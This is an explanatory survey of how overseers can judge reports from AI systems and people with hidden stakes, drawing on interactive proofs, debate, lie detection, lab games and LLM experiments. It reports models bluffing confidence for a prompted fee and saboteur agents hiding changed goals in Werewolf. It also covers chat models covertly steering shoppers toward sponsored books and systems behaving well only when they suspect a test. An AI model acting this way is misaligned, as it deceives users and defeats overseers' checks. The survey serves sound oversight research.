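Suppose a sender claims that two liquids differ, but the overseer cannot tell them apart. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose one, pours a glass and asks the sender which it is. If the liquids are identical, the sender can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. A sender therefore has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted, whatever it wants and however clever it is, a property computer scientists call soundness.

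Soundness lets the overseer trust a successful proof from any sender, but it doesn't let the overseer conclude anything from a failed one. A sender who wants the overseer to think that the liquids are the same can give wrong answers on purpose. Completeness, the second property of interactive proofs, guarantees only that a prover who follows the protocol can prove a true claim. To learn something from a failure, the overseer needs grounds for thinking that the sender wanted to succeed, much as it needs to know the sender's direction to interpret silence. It could also demand a proof of the opposite claim, if one exists, and draw no conclusion when the sender proves neither.

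The other limitation is that the claim must have a form the verifier can test. An overseer can state precisely what it means for two liquids to differ or for a calculation to be correct, but usually not what it means for a project to be good for the company. Soundness also doesn't prevent a sender from proving a series of true claims and leaving out the one that matters.

### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to handle questions that call for human judgement. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

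Two opposing systems can help a judge check a sum too long for the judge to add up. Suppose one system states the total of 1,024 expenses and the other disputes it. The first must then split that total into subtotals for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, so the second system picks that half and asks for it to be split again. After ten splits they disagree about one expense, and the judge can expose a false total by looking up that entry.

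The judge catches the false total only if the second system tries to win the debate. Suppose winning is worth w to that system, and having the judge accept the false total is worth k. Whenever k is greater than w, the system will lose on purpose by picking a half that adds up correctly. As with rewards for accuracy, the overseer needs an upper limit on k, the outside stake. Two copies of the same system might well share such a stake.

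Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with little time settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an enormous amount of time. Interactive proofs can settle the same questions with one prover that nobody has to trust. For questions with an exact mathematical form, debate therefore settles nothing that interactive proofs can't, and it adds an assumption about the debaters' motives. Its advantage is that the judge's last step can be a human opinion instead of a formal check.

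Perfect play is also a strong assumption. A dishonest debater may break its case into so many steps that the honest one cannot find the mistake, even when sure there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents rules under which the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof requires the argument to be stable, roughly meaning that small errors in estimating the probability of each step do not change the overall answer. The rules reduce the computation an honest debater needs, but they still require both debaters to try to win. Training rewards winning, but as with the code checker, a system that earned high rewards may have learned a different goal.

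### An imperfect lie detector

An overseer could also look for signs of lying. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a detector to a game of cheap talk. The state is 0 or 1, and the sender reports 0 or 1. The detector is more likely to sound an alarm if the report is false than if it is true. The overseer hears the report and any alarm and guesses the state. The sender always wants the guess to be wrong.

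Suppose a detector sounds an alarm for 90% of lies and 30% of true reports, and an overseer loses as much by believing a lie as by disbelieving a true report. When neither state is much more likely than the other, the overseer's equilibrium strategy is to believe every report that doesn't set off the alarm and disbelieve those that do with probability 5/6. The overseer then guesses correctly with probability 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75 if the report is a lie, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.75 if it is true.

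The overseer is therefore right three times in four whatever the sender says. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the overseer's expected payoff from its equilibrium strategy stays the same if the sender departs from its own, and they present this as protection against senders who are not fully rational. The calculation never uses the sender's payoffs, so the strategy also protects against senders who want something else entirely. But if the sender is honest, the overseer is still right only three times in four, when it could always be right by believing the sender.

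The overseer must know the detector's error rates, and those rates must apply to the sender it faces. Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors can be far less accurate on models with trained-in secrets than on models prompted to lie. Error rates measured on one kind of model may therefore not apply to another.

A detector changes what senders say, and the effect depends on how readily its alarm sounds. In equilibrium, three quarters of reports are true with the detector above, but only a quarter are true with one that sounds for 70% of lies and 10% of true reports. The overseer does equally well in both cases because it expects the lies and allows for them. The rate of lying is therefore a poor measure of how much a detector helps the overseer.

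Pawlick and colleagues also find that a better detector does not always hurt the sender. In their application, the sender is a company defending its network, and the attacker is in the overseer's position. Some of the company's machines are real and others are honeypots, decoys that record what an attacker does. The attacker wants to attack only the real machines. The company can disguise either kind as the other, but the attacker may detect the disguise.

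Suppose there are 140 real machines and 60 honeypots. With a weak detector that sounds for 70% of disguised machines and 50% of undisguised ones, the attacker does best to ignore the alarm and attack everything. With the better detector, at 90% and 30%, it attacks 105 real machines and 15 honeypots. The effect on the company depends on its stakes:

| The company's stakes | Payoff with the weak detector | Payoff with the better detector |
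|---|---|---|
| Loses 10 per real machine attacked, gains 2 per honeypot attacked | −1,280 | −1,020 |
| Loses 2 per real machine attacked, gains 10 per honeypot attacked | 320 | −60 |

The attacker behaves the same way in both rows, so it does not need to know the company's stakes. But someone could learn something about those stakes from whether the company welcomed better detection, since only a company with the stakes in the first row would welcome it.

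Senders who always want approval can gain from detection for a different reason. In the project example, if all senders are biased and there is no detector, the overseer ignores their reports and approves nothing. Now suppose the overseer has the detector that sounds for 90% of lies and 30% of true reports. Of 1,000 projects that senders call "good", 350 good ones and 50 bad ones do not set off the alarm. Since 87.5% of these 400 projects are good, the overseer approves them all and earns 200 units, and the senders get 400 approvals instead of none.

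If only one sender in five is biased, the overseer approves every project that a sender calls "good" even without the detector. Adding the detector cuts the biased senders' approvals from 200 to 80 and raises the overseer's gain from 200 units to 320. But the overseer has to know roughly how many senders are biased to decide what to do when the alarm sounds. With one biased sender in five, 62.5% of the "good" reports that set off the alarm are true, which is too few for approval. If one sender in twenty were biased, about 87% would be true, and the overseer would do better to ignore the alarm.

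## Evidence from people: laboratory games and the records of advisers

Theorists usually assume that the overseer discounts a report correctly given what it knows. In laboratory games, experimenters can check whether people do this, because they set the sender's payoffs and so know them even when the person receiving the advice does not.

### Gneezy's game

In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), Gneezy paired senders with receivers and gave each pair two options. Option A paid the receiver more, and option B paid the sender more. Only the sender saw the amounts, and the receiver did not know even whether the two players' interests conflicted. The sender told the receiver either "Option A will earn you more money than option B" or the reverse, and the receiver then chose for both of them. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) summarises the results and offers an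 explanation.

Two later experiments used the same payoffs. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, ran the game with 285 pairs in Germany. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, ran it online with 593 pairs of Americans for much smaller sums, with ten points worth 50 pence. The share of senders who lied was as follows:

| If the receiver chooses B instead of A | Gneezy | Sutter | Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues |
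|---|---|---|---|
| Sender gains 1, receiver loses 1 | 36% | 44% | 51% |
| Sender gains 1, receiver loses 10 | 17% | 35% | 35% |
| Sender gains 10, receiver loses 10 | 52% | 59% | 60% |

Receivers followed the message about 80% of the time in Gneezy's experiment, 72% in Sutter's and 87% in the online one. They could not adjust their trust to the stakes because they saw the same two messages in every version. At Gneezy's lying rates, a receiver who always followed the message would earn an average of $13.30 in the second version and $9.80 in the third, while choosing at random would earn $10 in either.

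Some senders gave up money to avoid lying. Gneezy ran a control in which the sender picked an option that took effect 80% of the time, matching the chance that a receiver would follow a message. In this control, 66%, 42% and 91% of people chose the option that favoured themselves, far more than had lied to get it. Gneezy concluded that people care about others and also dislike lying. Battigalli and colleagues show that guilt could explain how lying varied with the stakes. In their theory, a sender feels guilty if the receiver ends up with less than the sender thinks they expected. Poker players can therefore lie about a past hand without guilt, because nobody at the table expects the truth.

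People's reluctance to lie may help explain why they tend to reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2024) describes this greater openness as a consistent finding, but suggests that the narrow choice of messages in most experiments may encourage exaggeration. An AI system may not share this reluctance, so the lying rates in these games do not predict how often it would lie for a gain. The rates at which receivers followed a message are more relevant because they show how people act on advice when they do not know the adviser's stake.

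### True messages that senders expect the receiver to disbelieve

Sutter also asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. Between 25% and 32% of all senders, depending on the stakes, told the truth but expected the receiver not to follow the message. If they intended this, their messages were both honest and manipulative. Counting everyone who expected the receiver to pick the option that was worse for the receiver raises the rate of attempted deception to 67%, 61% and 89% in the three versions. Most attempts to deceive with the truth would have failed, because receivers usually followed the message.

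A sender might also tell the truth on principle but doubt that anyone will believe it. Sutter therefore had teams play the game and filmed their discussions. Most of the teams that sent the true message intended to deceive.

Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues separate the two motives with a second game, in which the sender's message directly determines the payment. The receiver makes no choice, so the sender no longer has to guess whether the receiver will believe the message. Someone who told the truth in the first game hoping to mislead the receiver should now lie, while a truthful pessimist should tell the truth again.

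Of the 68 senders whom Sutter's method would have classed as deceiving with the truth, 27 told the truth in the second game too, so they were probably just pessimists. Another 69 had lied in the first game but said they expected the receiver to do the opposite, as if they had meant to help. In the second game, 51 of them lied again, which suggests that the benevolent explanation was an excuse. Of the 233 who had seemed straightforwardly honest, 56 lied once their message determined the payment. The researchers conclude that about 63% of senders intended to deceive, compared with 49% by the earlier method.

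These classifications assume that people had the same motives in both games. Another 36 senders lied in the first game, expecting to be believed, and told the truth in the second. The researchers count them as deceivers who may have regretted it, but cannot determine their motives.

Only the researchers could draw these conclusions, because they knew the payoffs and saw both games. Receivers thought about two thirds of messages were true, but only about half were. The few receivers who went against the message were less confident that it was true than those who followed it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that people recognise a deceptive intention from a single message, and the receivers had almost no information that could have revealed one.

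An overseer could adapt the second game to an AI system by sometimes letting the system decide and comparing its choices with its recommendations. If it recommends A but picks B when it decides, the recommendation did not reflect its preferences. The comparison shows nothing if the system behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The overseer also still needs to know which option better serves the overseer's own interests.

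People can mislead without lying outright. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,615 participants, in which the sender gained if the receiver believed that the state was red. When it was actually blue, each sender could either tell the truth or use one particular form of deception. Depending on the sender, this was a direct lie, a claim not to know, part of the truth or silence. Senders were less willing to deceive when they could do so only by lying directly, although they did not expect evasion to work any better. The difference shrank when they knew that the receiver would later find out what they had done.

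Direct lies convinced receivers most, followed by partial truths. Yet receivers thought senders were equally likely to deceive in every version, so they seem to have responded to how clearly a message pointed to a choice rather than to the sender's likely motive. These results support Schauer and Zeckhauser's suspicion that paltering is common. An overseer who looked only for false statements would miss much of the deception in this experiment.

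### Two advisers with hidden biases

In principle, competing advisers can expose each other's bias. Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, tested what happens when the receiver doesn't know how biased each adviser is. Both senders knew the right decision, a number between −100 and 100. One wanted a decision up to 50 points too low, and the other wanted one up to 50 points too high. Each sender's exact bias was redrawn every round, and only that sender knew it. The receiver saw both messages and chose a number. Everyone then learned the right decision and all the payoffs, and new groups formed for the next round. The game ran for 24 or 32 rounds.

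Receivers mostly chose a number close to the average of the two messages, which gives each sender a reason to exaggerate more than the other. A sender who wants the decision to be S points above the true value, and expects the opponent to understate by x, does best to overstate by 2S + x. Suppose both senders have a bias of 25 and start by stating their own ideal decisions. Each would then do better by exaggerating by 75, then by 125, and so on to the end of the scale.

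Equal exaggerations cancel out when averaged, but the senders' biases usually differed. If each sender exaggerated by its own bias, an overseer who averaged their reports would have a mean error of about 8 points. If both exaggerated by twice their bias, the mean error would be about 17 points, still much smaller than the 50-point error an overseer could expect without advice.

Exaggeration increased over the session, and receivers' decisions became worse. Of 66 senders, only ten sent their least exaggerated message after their most exaggerated one. In some sessions the instructions called the senders lobbyists and warned that they might not want to tell the truth. At first these senders' biases influenced their messages more than other senders' biases did, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

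Minozzi and Woon (2016) likewise found that communication deteriorated with experience. Senders knew they had to exaggerate but did so less than was in their interest, and they responded only weakly to their own bias and to their opponents' past behavior. Any sender that wants to move an average, human or not, has the same incentive to exaggerate, so an AI system that calculated its best reply more exactly could escalate faster than these people did.

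In a further experiment, Minozzi and Woon (2019) varied the number of advisers, the size of their biases and whether they leaned the same way. Receivers recognised the exaggeration and corrected for it, and they learned more than theory predicts in every condition. But they did no better with two advisers than with one, even when the advisers competed. Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested advisers in settings like Battaglini's, where two biased experts can in theory reveal everything. Full revelation occurred in some settings, but revelation was usually partial.

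### Whether it helps to reveal the stakes

If people trust advice too much because they don't know the adviser's stake, telling them about it looks like the obvious remedy. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. An adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure to each of them. Some advisers were paid for the accuracy of the estimate and others for how high it was. Some of the people who received advice from the second group knew how their adviser was paid. The averages, rounded to the nearest dollar, were:

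| How the adviser was paid | Advice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| For a high estimate, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| For a high estimate, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made people more sceptical, and they took about $6 off the advice instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the final estimates went up. People who knew about the conflict of interest earned less than those who did not, and their advisers earned more.

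Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher advice. Advisers may feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair, and they may also exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. The first reason might not apply to an AI system, but the second applies to any sender that wants a high estimate and expects scepticism.

Later evidence is less discouraging. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found no effect of disclosure on how truthful advisers were or how much people trusted them. Advisers did not find deception more acceptable when the other person knew the adviser's interests. Disclosure therefore need not backfire, but it did not protect the person receiving the advice in either experiment. The theory in which knowing the bias improves decisions assumes that the overseer works out how the sender will respond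 to disclosure, and the people estimating the coins did not allow enough for that response.

Letting people check part of a claim worked better. In an experiment from *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), a sender sees two numbers from 1 to 9 and makes a claim about both. The receiver wants to accept if the numbers add up to at least a threshold, while the sender always wants acceptance. Receivers earned significantly more when they could see one of the numbers than when they had only the sender's claim. It made no significant difference whether the receiver or the sender chose which number to reveal.

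With a threshold of 11, 36 of the 81 possible pairs are good, so a receiver who rejects every pair is right 56% of the time. If the receiver looks at one number at random and accepts when it is at least 6, it is right 75% of the time. The improvement doesn't depend on what the sender wants, because the receiver ignores the claim and picks the number itself. If the sender picks the number, the receiver has to allow for the possibility that it was chosen to influence the decision. Senders in the experiment almost always showed the higher number, as expected from someone known to want acceptance.

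Checking only part of the report was still useful, which is encouraging for an overseer who can verify only part of what an AI system reports. But in the game, the two numbers counted equally and the decision-maker knew exactly how they determined the right decision. An overseer could gain much less from spot checks if the AI system knew a decisive fact that none of them covered.

### Markets with manipulators

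Laboratory markets test whether other informed people can correct a manipulator. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter had participants trade an asset that was worth 0, 40 or 100. Each trader knew one value it did not have. If one trader knew it was not worth 0 and another knew it was not worth 100, they could together conclude that it was worth 40, so the price could be accurate only if it reflected what both of them knew.

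In some sessions, half of the traders also received a bonus for higher prices, and everyone knew this. These manipulators made higher offers, but the other traders became more willing to sell and less willing to buy at a given price. Prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators. The other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price, so they could correct for that bias, much as an overseer subtracts a known bias from a report.

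Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, added managers who had to base a decision on the price, and made the presence of manipulators uncertain. The managers relied less on prices when manipulation was possible. Suspicion alone led them to make worse decisions even in markets that nobody was manipulating, where the price was still informative.

The first experiment is about the price, while the second is mainly about the people who read it. A market may resist manipulation and still lose its value to an overseer who cannot tell that it has done so. The first result may not apply to an AI system that knows things nobody else knows, because every trader in that experiment had some information of their own.

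### How investors read analysts

Real advisers face larger stakes and more experienced audiences than participants in laboratory games. Stock analysts tend to recommend shares too favourably, particularly when their employer has underwritten the company's share issue (helped the company sell its shares). In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared large and small trades on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued recommendations, using trade size as a sign of whether an institution or an individual had made the trade.

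| Recommendation | Response in large trades | Response in small trades |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Net buying | Net buying |
| Buy | None | Net buying |
| Hold | Net selling | None |

Large traders read each rating as roughly one step worse than its wording, and discounted ratings even more when the analyst's employer was an underwriter. Small traders took the ratings literally. They may have been naive about the analysts' incentives, or may have decided that learning about them was not worth the time or money.

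Experienced readers can therefore correct for a bias that is common and publicly known. The trading data don't show that these readers can tell which individual analysts are biased. Underwriting is also a visible sign of a conflict of interest, and an AI system with hidden stakes might not give such a sign. The bias isn't necessarily dishonest either, because an analyst may recommend a share out of real optimism.

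Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated these explanations in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014) by comparing analysts' recommendations, which small investors tend to follow, with their earnings forecasts, which matter more to large investors. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both. One who wants to attract small investors and please the company's managers has reason to recommend the share strongly but keep the earnings forecast modest, because managers like to announce profits that beat the forecast. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that this pattern was common, and more frequent where analysts had stronger incentives to distort.

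The method needs two reports that reflect the same belief but affect the sender's interests differently. An overseer could ask an AI system for both a recommendation and a checkable forecast on the same question, or ask the question on behalf of different people whose decisions would affect the system differently. A contradiction would suggest a motive, unless the system reasoned badly. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence of honesty, since a strategic sender could exaggerate in both reports if it gained from both or expected someone to compare them.

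### What a skewed forecast record can mean

An official whose revenue forecasts are too low in three years out of four may gain from low forecasts or may have made an honest mistake. The official may also be forecasting cautiously because overestimates do more harm than underestimates, perhaps by leaving a government short of money. Economists describe this last case with a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible error would be.

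Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, estimate the loss function from the forecasts instead of assuming that it is symmetric. In the simplest version, a forecaster loses α for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 − α for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast slightly saves α if the outcome is higher and costs 1 − α if it is lower. At the best forecast these effects balance:

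α × P(outcome above forecast) = (1 − α) × P(outcome below forecast)

The outcome then falls below the forecast with probability α. If revenue falls short of the forecast in a quarter of years, α is 0.25, which means the forecaster treats an overestimate as three times as bad as an underestimate of the same size.

With only that one frequency, any skewed record would look rational for some value of α, so the method tests whether the same α fits under different conditions. If outcomes fall short of the forecast in 25% of ordinary years but 40% of years after a recession, and the forecaster knew about the recession, no single α explains both. Elliott and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of government deficits by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and found that allowing for asymmetric losses can reverse the conclusion about whether forecasts are rational.

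In *Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss*, Patton and Timmermann (2007) derive tests that require less knowledge of the loss function but more assumptions about the outcomes. Suppose that only the average and spread of the outcomes change over time, and that the loss depends only on the error and keeps its shape when all errors grow in proportion. How often outcomes fall below a good forecaster's forecasts should then not depend on what was known in advance. An overseer can test this without knowing how asymmetric the losses are.

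But neither approach identifies a hidden stake. Suppose revenue is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 110 in a calm year and from 80 to 120 in a volatile one. The official knows which kind of year it is. Four kinds of official would issue these forecasts:

| Official | Calm year | Volatile year | Revenue falls below the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats overestimates as three times as costly | 95 | 90 | 25% in both |
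| Pays 1 per unit of error, gains 0.5 per unit by which the forecast is lower | 95 | 90 | 25% in both |
| Always underestimates revenue by 5 through an honest mistake | 95 | 95 | 25%, then 37.5% |
| Pays the square of the error, gains 10 per unit by which the forecast is lower | 95 | 95 | 25%, then 37.5% |

The first two officials leave identical records, although one is cautious and the other gains from low forecasts. This is because their losses differ only by a constant factor and by an amount that depends only on revenue, which neither can influence. Mensch's analyst faces the same limit when inferring a sender's payoffs from decisions. The last two officials also leave identical records, and both fail the test because revenue falls short of their forecasts more often in volatile years. An overseer who took this failure as proof of an honest mistake would be wrong about the official with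 the stake.

To tell the officials in each pair apart, the overseer needs years in which the suspected gain from a low forecast disappears. The interested officials would then forecast 100, while the cautious one would stay cautious and the mistaken one would repeat the mistake. Such comparisons are rare in history, but developers could create them for an AI system by asking it for the same forecast while varying the consequences, much as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention.

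## Evidence from language models with a stake in the answer

A language model can have a stake in the answer because researchers wrote one into the prompt, for example by saying that the model earns a fee whenever the user follows its advice, or because training left it with aims that nobody chose. When researchers write the stake, they know the model's payoffs, as in laboratory games with people, and can measure how far its reports depart from the truth. But a model that exaggerates in such an experiment may only be following instructions, so the result may not carry over to aims it acquired in training. Most controlled experiments use stakes written into the prompt, while much of the evidence on aims that arise in training comes from the records of developers and testers.

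### Models that know their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model. Each prompt gave the state to six decimal places, both payoff formulas and the bias, and asked for one short message. The researchers logged 39,569 calls across 200 states, five biases from 0 to 0.12 and several prompt wordings.

In equilibrium, a biased sender would reveal only an interval containing the true state. Under the ordinary prompts, the models instead mostly reported the true state plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.50 would report 0.62. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The fit was looser at a bias of 0.12, but the messages still scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise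 their own payoff made almost no difference.

Like the sellers who habitually add ten points to a quality score, these models made false statements that need not deceive anyone. The receiver in the study was a statistical program that had learned how each model's numbers related to the true state at each bias. It could subtract the exaggeration and recover the state, so the sender gained nothing by exaggerating.

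Lack of skill does not fully explain the models' openness. When a prompt revealed how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. But using intervals usually left the sender worse off, because the receiving program had already learned to correct for the bias. At a bias of 0.12, a fully revealing sender loses 0.014 on average against such a receiver, while one that reports the equilibrium intervals loses 0.050. The experiment therefore does not show what these models would do if vagueness improved the sender's payoff.

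The researchers' original software read the message "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made one highly informative sender look almost uninformative. They found the mistake by checking the raw messages. An overseer who relies on software to score a model's honesty could make the same kind of error.

### What happens if the bias is hidden

The experiment did not test an overseer who doesn't know the bias, but a calculation shows what such an overseer could learn from senders that behave this way. Suppose the bias is 0 or 0.12 with equal probability, and every sender reports exactly the state plus its bias. Unbiased senders then report from 0 to 1, and biased senders from 0.12 to 1.12. Any report between 0.12 and 1 could come from either type, and 88% of each type's reports fall in that range.

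A report of 0.70, for example, may come from a state of 0.70 or 0.58. The two are equally likely, so the overseer's best guess is 0.64, which is off by 0.06 either way. The mean squared error over all reports is 0.003, less than a tenth of the 0.035 it would be in equilibrium if the overseer knew the sender's bias was 0.12. The overseer decides well, but after hearing 0.70 it still gives the sender a 50% chance of being biased.

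More reports help only when one falls near an end of the scale. A report below 0.12 can come only from an unbiased sender, and one above 1 only from a biased sender. After 20 reports, there is a 92% chance that at least one has revealed whether the sender is biased. On a much longer scale, such reports would be rare, so the overseer might wait a very long time for one.

If the offset in the reports is constant and outcomes show the state exactly, the overseer can find the offset from a single outcome. For example, if it hears 0.70 and later learns that the state was 0.58, it can subtract 0.12 from every later report. If outcomes instead measure the state with an error whose standard deviation is 0.3, the overseer needs about 25 of them before an offset of 0.12 reaches two standard errors. Even then, as with the skewed revenue forecasts, the overseer still does not know the motive behind the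 offset.

Hiding the bias also gives the sender a reason to exaggerate. If the sender is biased, an overseer who subtracts 0.06 from the report chooses a value 0.06 above the state, halfway to what the sender wants. A sender that foresaw the correction would add 0.18 instead of 0.12, and the simple decoding would fail.

### A fee for sounding confident

The model in the Confidence Game experiments did try to influence the user's decision. Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In each prompt, they told the model its probability of succeeding at the task, either 0.85 or 0.15, and that it would earn a fee if the user delegated. The model then had to report one of the two probabilities. The researchers varied how much the user trusted the agent and how much the agent valued the next fee, and collected about 4,000 reports.

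The model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of the tasks that, according to the prompt, it would probably fail. It would have gained by bluffing more often. In the cases where a strategic agent should in theory always bluff, including when it puts most weight on the current fee, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It expected the user to delegate after a confident report about two thirds of the time, in situations where she would always have done so. A model that predicted users better would therefore have had more reason to bluff.

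Arghal and colleagues then calculated that, because of this behaviour, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to honest agents. They attribute 71% of this loss to information that the reports no longer carry, which no user can recover however well she understands the agent. The other 29% comes from believing reports that a better-informed user would discount.

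The experiment's own figures show why the split depends on the agent's ability. A completed task is worth 1 to the user, the fee is 0.1 and doing the task herself costs 0.5, so she should delegate if the chance of success is above 0.6. Suppose she knows the agent's ability, and that able and less able agents both bluff at the measured rates. Her gains over 100 tasks, compared with doing everything herself, are:

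| | Agent finds 80% of tasks easy | Agent finds 20% of tasks easy |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after a confident report | 76% | 36% |
| Gain if the agent were honest | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Gain if she believes every report | 14.6 | −15.2 |
| Gain if she responds as well as possible | 14.6 | 0 |

With the able agent, she should still delegate after every confident report, so she cannot recover any of the 5.4 units she loses to bluffing. With the less able agent, she should ignore the reports. That saves her 15.2 units, but she still forgoes the 5 an honest agent would have brought her.

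The model also inflated its confidence when nobody told it its chance of success. The researchers asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once plainly and once as part of the game. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points on average when asked plainly and by 19 in the game. The game also made its reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the model reported a confidence of at least 0.90, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. An overseer could make the same comparison by asking a question with and without a fee at stake, just as they could vary the consequences of a revenue forecast.

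The size of these effects depends heavily on the prompt. The prompt described the model as "strategic" and included the statement that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, which comes close to encouraging it to mislead. Other wordings raised the user's loss to as much as 85%. The experiments used only one model, so they show that a current model can manipulate its confidence reports for a stated fee, but not how often models in general do so.

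### A changed goal that hardly shows in conversation

In those experiments the sender made one report at a time. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a longer conversation reveals more. In it, language models play Werewolf, a party game in which two hidden werewolves try to eliminate six villagers. One villager, the seer, can learn another player's role each night, and a second villager, the doctor, can protect one player from attack. During the day, everyone talks and then votes to expel someone.

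In each game, the researchers changed at most one player's objective. That player kept its role but played only for its own survival or, as a saboteur, secretly played for the other side to win. With Qwen 3.5, one of the four models tested, the village won 70% of games when an ordinary villager was loyal and 33% when that villager was a saboteur. There were only 30 games of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

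The players' private reasoning and private actions differed clearly between objectives. A doctor played by Qwen protected itself 6% of the time when loyal and 38% when it cared only about survival. Saboteurs also voted differently. But public statements made under different objectives largely overlapped in meaning when the researchers compared them using a model that turns text into numbers. How often a player spoke didn't reliably indicate its objective either.

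Across all four models, the average share of a seer's statements that revealed its role or findings was 53% when it was loyal, 45% when it was a saboteur, and 37% when its only goal was survival. An analyst could see this difference by comparing many games, but it would be of little use to a player in a single game, because a quiet seer looks much like an ordinary villager with nothing to reveal.

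Warning the players hardly helped. When the researchers periodically asked them whether somebody might have departed from the expected goal, they mostly failed to identify the player who had. This setting is harder than most advice because some players are supposed to lie. The result still suggests that an overseer who can see a model's reasoning and actions would learn more from them than from its conversation.

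### Whether people notice an AI steering them

Shoppers usually see only their conversation with an AI model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading AI models. In some conditions, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

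Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
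| Chat that also tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion that the model tries to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the model tried to persuade them as when they used the search page, and the five models did not differ significantly. If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The model's persuasion raised that share by about 41 percentage points, but hiding the persuasion reduced the gain to 21 points. A sponsor that feared detection might accept the smaller effect. Labels and a warning made no significant difference to what people chose, in line with the earlier experiments on disclosing an adviser's interests.

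Most people failed because they noticed no bias. Only 22% reported any when the model tried to persuade them openly, and 15% when it concealed the attempt. Those who did usually named the right books. But suspicion alone is weak evidence of covert persuasion. Salvi and colleagues' figures imply that about 10% of people also reported bias when the chat only listed sponsored books first. If half of all shopping assistants did that and half persuaded covertly, a user's suspicion of bias would raise the probability of covert persuasion from 50% to only about 60%.

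An outside analyst who knew which books were sponsored would have a much easier task. With concealed persuasion, people chose sponsored books about 41% of the time instead of 20%, a gap that reaches two standard errors after about 15 choices. Without the list of sponsored books, which reveals the sender's stakes, the analyst would see only a series of plausible recommendations.

It is less clear how much of this steering was manipulative, in the sense of leading people to a choice they would have rejected if fully informed. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points from roughly a third in the persuasion conditions. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. However, the researchers did not offer them a different book, so some may have valued theirs at more than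 a dollar but preferred another title.

The model that talks to the user may not know the full objective behind its advice. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) found that one model's recommendations leaned against a hidden target when the model saw the manipulative objective directly, but towards the target when other AI agents had rewritten and relayed that objective. Questioning only the last model in such a chain may therefore reveal little about where the preference came from.

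### When training supplies the motive

A model that exaggerates because its prompt describes a stake can stop when the prompt changes, but training can make a way of reporting habitual. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) gives a simple case, using small learning programs rather than language models. One program plays a professor who earns 1 whenever a recruiter hires a student. The other plays the recruiter, who gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. A third of the students are strong, and the recruiter can see the professor's rule for recommending students.

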